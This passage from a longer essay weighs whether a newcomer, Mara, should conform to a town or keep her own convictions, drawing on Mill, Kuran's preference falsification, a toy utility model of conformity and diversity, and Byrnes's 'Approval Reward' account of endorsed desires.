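One reason to value diversity is that people are fallible, so they benefit from trying different "experiments of living" and seeing how these turn out. Mill thinks diversity is good until people are much better at recognising all sides of the truth. On this view, diversity is a means of learning, and a fully informed person would have less need of it, just as Mara no longer needs her neighbours' opinions about the boatyard once she has read its accounts.

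Another argument for diversity is that a way of life has to fit the person living it. A man can't get a coat or boots to fit him unless they are made to his measure or he has a warehouse full to choose from, and Mill thinks it is even harder to fit him with a life. This argument would still hold if people were fully informed, but it supports differences only as far as people's needs and tastes differ.

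He also argues that choosing exercises a person's judgement. He accepts that customs are evidence of what other people have learned from experience, but their experience may have been narrow, they may have misread it, or its lessons may not suit someone with an unusual character. Even when a custom is good and suits a person, following it merely because it is the custom gives her no practice in judging. This counts against P, the life in which Mara adopts the town's values wholesale, although he allows that following a custom intelligently is better than following it blindly.

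Mill's description of his contemporaries raises a problem for anyone who judges lives by idealised preferences. He says it never occurs to them to have "any inclination, except for what is customary". If they are not suppressing other tastes in order to fit in, an idealisation procedure could not uncover any by removing social pressure.

Finally, Mill wants people to see that differences are good, "even though not for the better". This is the closest he comes to valuing diversity for its own sake, but even here he argues partly from consequences. When public opinion is oppressive, he says, refusing to follow custom is itself a service to others. He also claims that variety made Europe progress while uniform customs kept China stationary, but this comparison is too crude to prove much.

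Mara's friend can test whether Mara values diversity for its own sake by asking her to suppose that everyone in the town has reflected freely, learned everything there is to learn and reached the same convictions. In this imagined town, nobody needs experiments any more, and the shared way of life suits everyone. If Mara still thinks something is missing, she values diversity for its own sake.

### Differences that nobody sees

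A town may already contain more diversity than its residents realise. The economist Timur Kuran calls what a person would express without social pressure her private preference, and what she conveys to others her public preference. He defines preference falsification as choosing a public preference that differs from the private one (definitions quoted in Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*).

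Actions can mislead observers just as words can. Kuran (1990), in *Private and Public Preferences*, gives the example of a man who joins a riot against the government. His action shows that he would rather riot than not, but he may be doing so only because he thinks it dangerous to stay out, not because he wants a new government. Lomasky, reviewing Kuran's later book on the subject, singles out its analyses of the sudden collapse of communism in Eastern Europe, the long survival of India's caste system and the rarity of open opposition to affirmative action in the United States.

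Falsification can preserve arrangements that most people dislike, and make them look stable when they aren't. According to a summary of Kuran's thesis in Econlib's *Why does the adult world seem a lot like high school?*, a minor event can then set off a bandwagon. Suppose ten of Mara's neighbours privately oppose the boatyard subsidy. The first would say so if one other person did, the second if two others did, and so on up to the tenth, so they all stay silent. If Mara speaks up, the first neighbour joins her, then the second, until all ten have spoken. But if the second had needed three others, only Mara and the first would have spoken, and the town would still have looked nearly unanimous.

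People can agree in public without hiding anything. Rasmusen (1998) points out that Kuran mentions informational influence but doesn't fully fit it into his theory. Someone who prefers to conform may also be open about that preference.

Mara therefore has to decide which differences she values. The silent town may already have plenty of differences in what people privately believe, but those are not enough if she values differences in how people live.

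### A town where everybody wants both

An invented example shows what happens when everyone in a large town has both wants. Each resident chooses how many days a month to spend on the boats. Her taste, t, is the number she would choose if she ignored everyone else, x is the number she actually chooses, and m is the average taste in the town. Her utility is

−(1 − c)(x − t)² − c(x − m)² + d × the variance of everyone's x.

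A person loses something by departing from her own taste and something by departing from the average. The weight c measures how strongly she wants to conform. She also gains something if people's choices vary, and d measures how strongly she values diversity.

One person's choice has almost no effect on the variance in a large town, so she ignores it when she decides. The best she can do for herself is to choose

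x = (1 − c)t + cm.

If c is 0.5, she goes halfway from her own taste to the town's average. If the average is 10 days on the boats, someone whose taste is for 2 days spends 6, and someone whose taste is for 14 spends 12. Every distance from the average halves, so the variance of choices is a quarter of the variance of tastes.

Let k be the share of the way that everyone moves towards the average. At k = 0 they all follow their own tastes, and at k = 1 they all do the same thing. If we measure in units of the variance of tastes, average utility is

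−(1 − c)k² − (c − d)(1 − k)².

If c is 0.5 and d is 0.2, people choose k = 0.5, which gives an average of −0.2. They would do best on average at k = 0.375, which gives −0.1875. So they conform more than is good for them by their own standards, although each of them is choosing sensibly.

Suppose someone's taste is one unit from the average. If she moved only 37.5% of the way towards it instead of half, she would lose about 0.016. The extra variety would be worth about 0.028 to the town, but in a town of 10,000 people her share would be about three millionths. So she has no reason of her own to do it, even though she would be glad if everybody did.

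Not everybody would gain from the change, however. All residents would enjoy the extra variety equally, but people with unusual tastes would have to give up more of the closeness to others that they wanted. Mill is right in this town to call eccentricity a service, but if tastes follow a bell curve, the 18% or so of residents furthest from the average would be worse off for providing it.

Wanting to be distinct would work differently. Suppose residents didn't care about the town's variety but each liked being far from the average, with the same weight of 0.2. Each would then choose k = 0.375 without any thought for the others. Unlike a taste for standing out, valuing diversity may not change what a person does, so an observer who infers people's wants from their choices could easily conclude that nobody in the original town values diversity.

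### What a judge recommends if he leaves a want out

A judge who launders some of the residents' wants will recommend a different k. In the table, he always counts the residents' own tastes and considers values of k from 0 to 1. The last column shows how well his recommendation satisfies everything the residents want.

| Social wants he counts | Best k | Average utility with both wants counted |
|---|---|---|
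| Conformity and diversity | 0.375 | −0.1875 |
| Conformity only | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| Diversity only | 0 | −0.3 |
| Neither | 0 | −0.3 |

A judge who thinks that conformity is a weakness and ignores it will tell everyone to follow their own tastes. By the residents' standards, this is worse than what they chose without him, because they conformed only slightly too much and he has removed all conformity. His advice would be better than their own choices only if d were greater than a third.

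He might defend leaving conformity out by citing Dworkin's rule against counting external preferences, but that rule also excludes the value people place on diversity. If he instead classified conformity as a personal preference and excluded only diversity, he would recommend k = 0.5, which is what people already do. This reclassification changes his answer from 0 to 0.5, but neither value best satisfies what the residents themselves want.

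The result also depends on what the conformists are trying to match. In the example, they want to be near the average. If they instead wanted to be near each neighbour they meet, they would still choose k = 0.5, but the best k would rise to about 0.62, because how close people are to each other would depend on the whole town's choices. People would then conform too little, even though they valued diversity as much as before.

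The weights are invented, and nobody has measured c or d in a real town. A judge can safely conclude from the example only that when people care about both their own position and the overall pattern, he can't find the best pattern by adding up what each person chooses alone.

### When tastes follow choices

In the example, people's tastes stay fixed while they compromise. Kuran and Sandholm (2008), in *Cultural Integration and Its Discontents*, study what happens when tastes can change. People in their model also balance their own tastes against the benefit of coordinating with others. But their tastes gradually move towards what they do, because children learn from both the preferences and the behaviour of their parents, and because people persuade themselves to like what they have been doing. As an example of self-persuasion, Kuran and Sandholm cite an experiment in which people who had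 agreed to display a tiny public service slogan became much more willing to accept a large, ugly billboard.

With c at 0.5, each resident behaves as if her taste were halfway to the average, so her taste starts moving toward that point. She then compromises between her new taste and the average, and her taste moves again. The gap between her taste and the average halves at regular intervals, and eventually everyone's tastes are alike.

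The residents' average utility rises throughout this process, from −0.2 towards zero, because nobody has to compromise any more and they gain more from agreement than they lose in variety. Judged by the tastes they started with, though, the final town scores −0.5, much worse than any outcome in the table. This is the problem of Paul, the artist who could become a contented banker, on the scale of a town. Valuing diversity doesn't prevent it, because nobody acts on that value when choosing how to live.

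Kuran and Sandholm also consider two communities that mix. If each cares equally about coordinating with the other, a community of 1,000 has 10% of the influence on where both end up, and a community of 9,000 has 90%. If the smaller community cares twice as much about coordinating, its influence falls to about 5%. Strict conformity within a community doesn't increase its influence. Kuran and Sandholm conclude that policies to integrate communities tend to undermine policies to preserve their cultures, though a steady flow of newcomers can preserve some differences.

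Their evidence is mostly theoretical, but they cite research on the US military, which is less segregated than civilian life. African Americans who serve differ less in their preferences from the military as a whole than African American civilians do from other civilians. They acknowledge that this is partly because people choose whether to enlist.

### Which want would survive reflection

Many people would expect valuing diversity to survive reflection better than wanting to conform. People are often embarrassed to learn that they hold an opinion because their friends do, and may give it up, as Betty would have given up her cause, but hardly anyone is embarrassed to learn that they like living among people who differ. If reflection makes people see where their wants came from, it should weaken their wish to conform without changing how much they value diversity.

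But Mara's love of diversity may be just as social in origin if she picked it up from her friends in the city. Golman (2021) notes that the motives to conform and to be unique both affect how people express their identities, though how much they do so may vary with culture and context.

Steven Byrnes's *Social drives 2* (2025) offers an account of motivation that would explain why one of her wants feels more respectable than the other. Byrnes works on AI safety, and studies human social instincts partly to decide whether future AI systems should have something like them. He proposes that the brain has an innate "Approval Reward" that makes people feel pleasure when friends and people they admire seem pleased with them, and displeasure when those people seem displeased. Imagining these reactions produces a fainter version of the same feelings, and Byrnes suspects that many people do this thousands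 of times a day without noticing.

Byrnes then explains how approval influences the desires that people endorse. Thinking about a book is different from thinking of oneself as someone who reads books. Thoughts about oneself bring to mind how one looks to others, so they tend to feel good when others admire the activity. He argues that people regard a desire as truly their own when it feels good in thoughts like these. They also want to have such desires, use willpower to act on them and would strengthen them if they could change themselves.

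Suppose a man likes both reading in bed and walking alone. If his friends admire the outdoors and find reading embarrassing, he'll probably say he skipped his walk because he is addicted to a silly book. If they admire well-read people, he'll say restlessness kept him from reading. He has the same two urges in both cases, but he disowns the one his friends admire less.

If Byrnes is right, a person's meta-preferences are not an independent check on social influence. Mara may disown her wish to agree with the town because the people she admires look down on conformists. If she came to admire the town's elders, who value loyalty, she might disown her love of diversity as an affectation from her city days. Byrnes thinks that people who rebel to be authentic are almost always following norms too, but norms from somewhere else. Their friends may admire uniqueness, for example.

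This account is speculative. Byrnes acknowledges that nobody has yet identified the groups of neurons it relies on, and many of his examples come from his own experience. He claims only that approval has a disproportionate effect on which desires people endorse, so other things can matter too. Studying people who feel little Approval Reward, as he thinks some sociopaths do, could test the account, since their endorsed desires should depend less on what others admire. When a reader asked about such people in the discussion of *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, Byrnes replied that he didn't know how to model their reflective desires.

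Mara can use the idea without settling the neuroscience. She could think about each want while imagining different people listening. If she is proud of her love of diversity in front of her city friends and ashamed of it in front of the elders, and the reverse for her wish to conform, she has mainly learned whose approval she cares about. If she would defend both wants to both audiences, she has little reason to discard either.

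### What this means for Mara's three options

Suppose both wants survive. In the boats example, P corresponds to k = 1 and R, the life apart, to k = 0. Q, in which Mara joins in but keeps some convictions, falls in between. If her taste is one unit from the average and she gives equal weight to her own taste and to conformity, her loss is 0.5 under either P or R, and only 0.25 if she goes halfway. The halfway loss is smaller because the distances are squared, which makes two small departures count for less than one large one. If the loss were proportional to the distance, it would be 0.5 in all three cases. The choice therefore depends on whether Mara minds two partial compromises less than one complete sacrifice, which her friend has to ask her.

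Mara's friend also has to reconsider the diversity scores, which were 0 for P, 3 for Q and 4 for R. If Mara values the variety of the whole town, the three lives should score almost the same for diversity, because one newcomer barely changes the town. Conformity would then favour P. She could adopt the town's values and still vote for anything that made it easier for her neighbours to differ. If she wants to be distinct herself, the original scores make more sense.

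Mara may also care about her own small contribution to diversity because she wants to do her part, which is why many people vote although a single vote hardly ever decides an election. If so, she can ask how much she would like everyone to conform and then conform that much herself. In the example, this would mean a version of Q in which she keeps somewhat more of her own convictions than she would if she thought only about her own comfort.

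R may be a poor way to contribute. If she lives apart, few people will see how she lives, so she can't do much of the service Mill had in mind. In Q, her neighbours would work beside someone who disagreed with them and got along well. If that is what she values, Q could score higher than R on both diversity and conformity, and then no weighting of the two would put R first.

Q will only work this way if Mara's neighbours know what she thinks. If she joins in every day and keeps quiet about her disagreements, they will see another supporter of the boatyard. And if Kuran and Sandholm are right about how tastes change, her convictions may gradually follow her behaviour until she is living P without having chosen it. Kuran and Sandholm find that people assimilate more slowly when they spend more time among their own group, so Mara might slow the change by going back to the city every few weeks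 to see her old friends. She could also tell her neighbours over supper which of their opinions she doesn't share.
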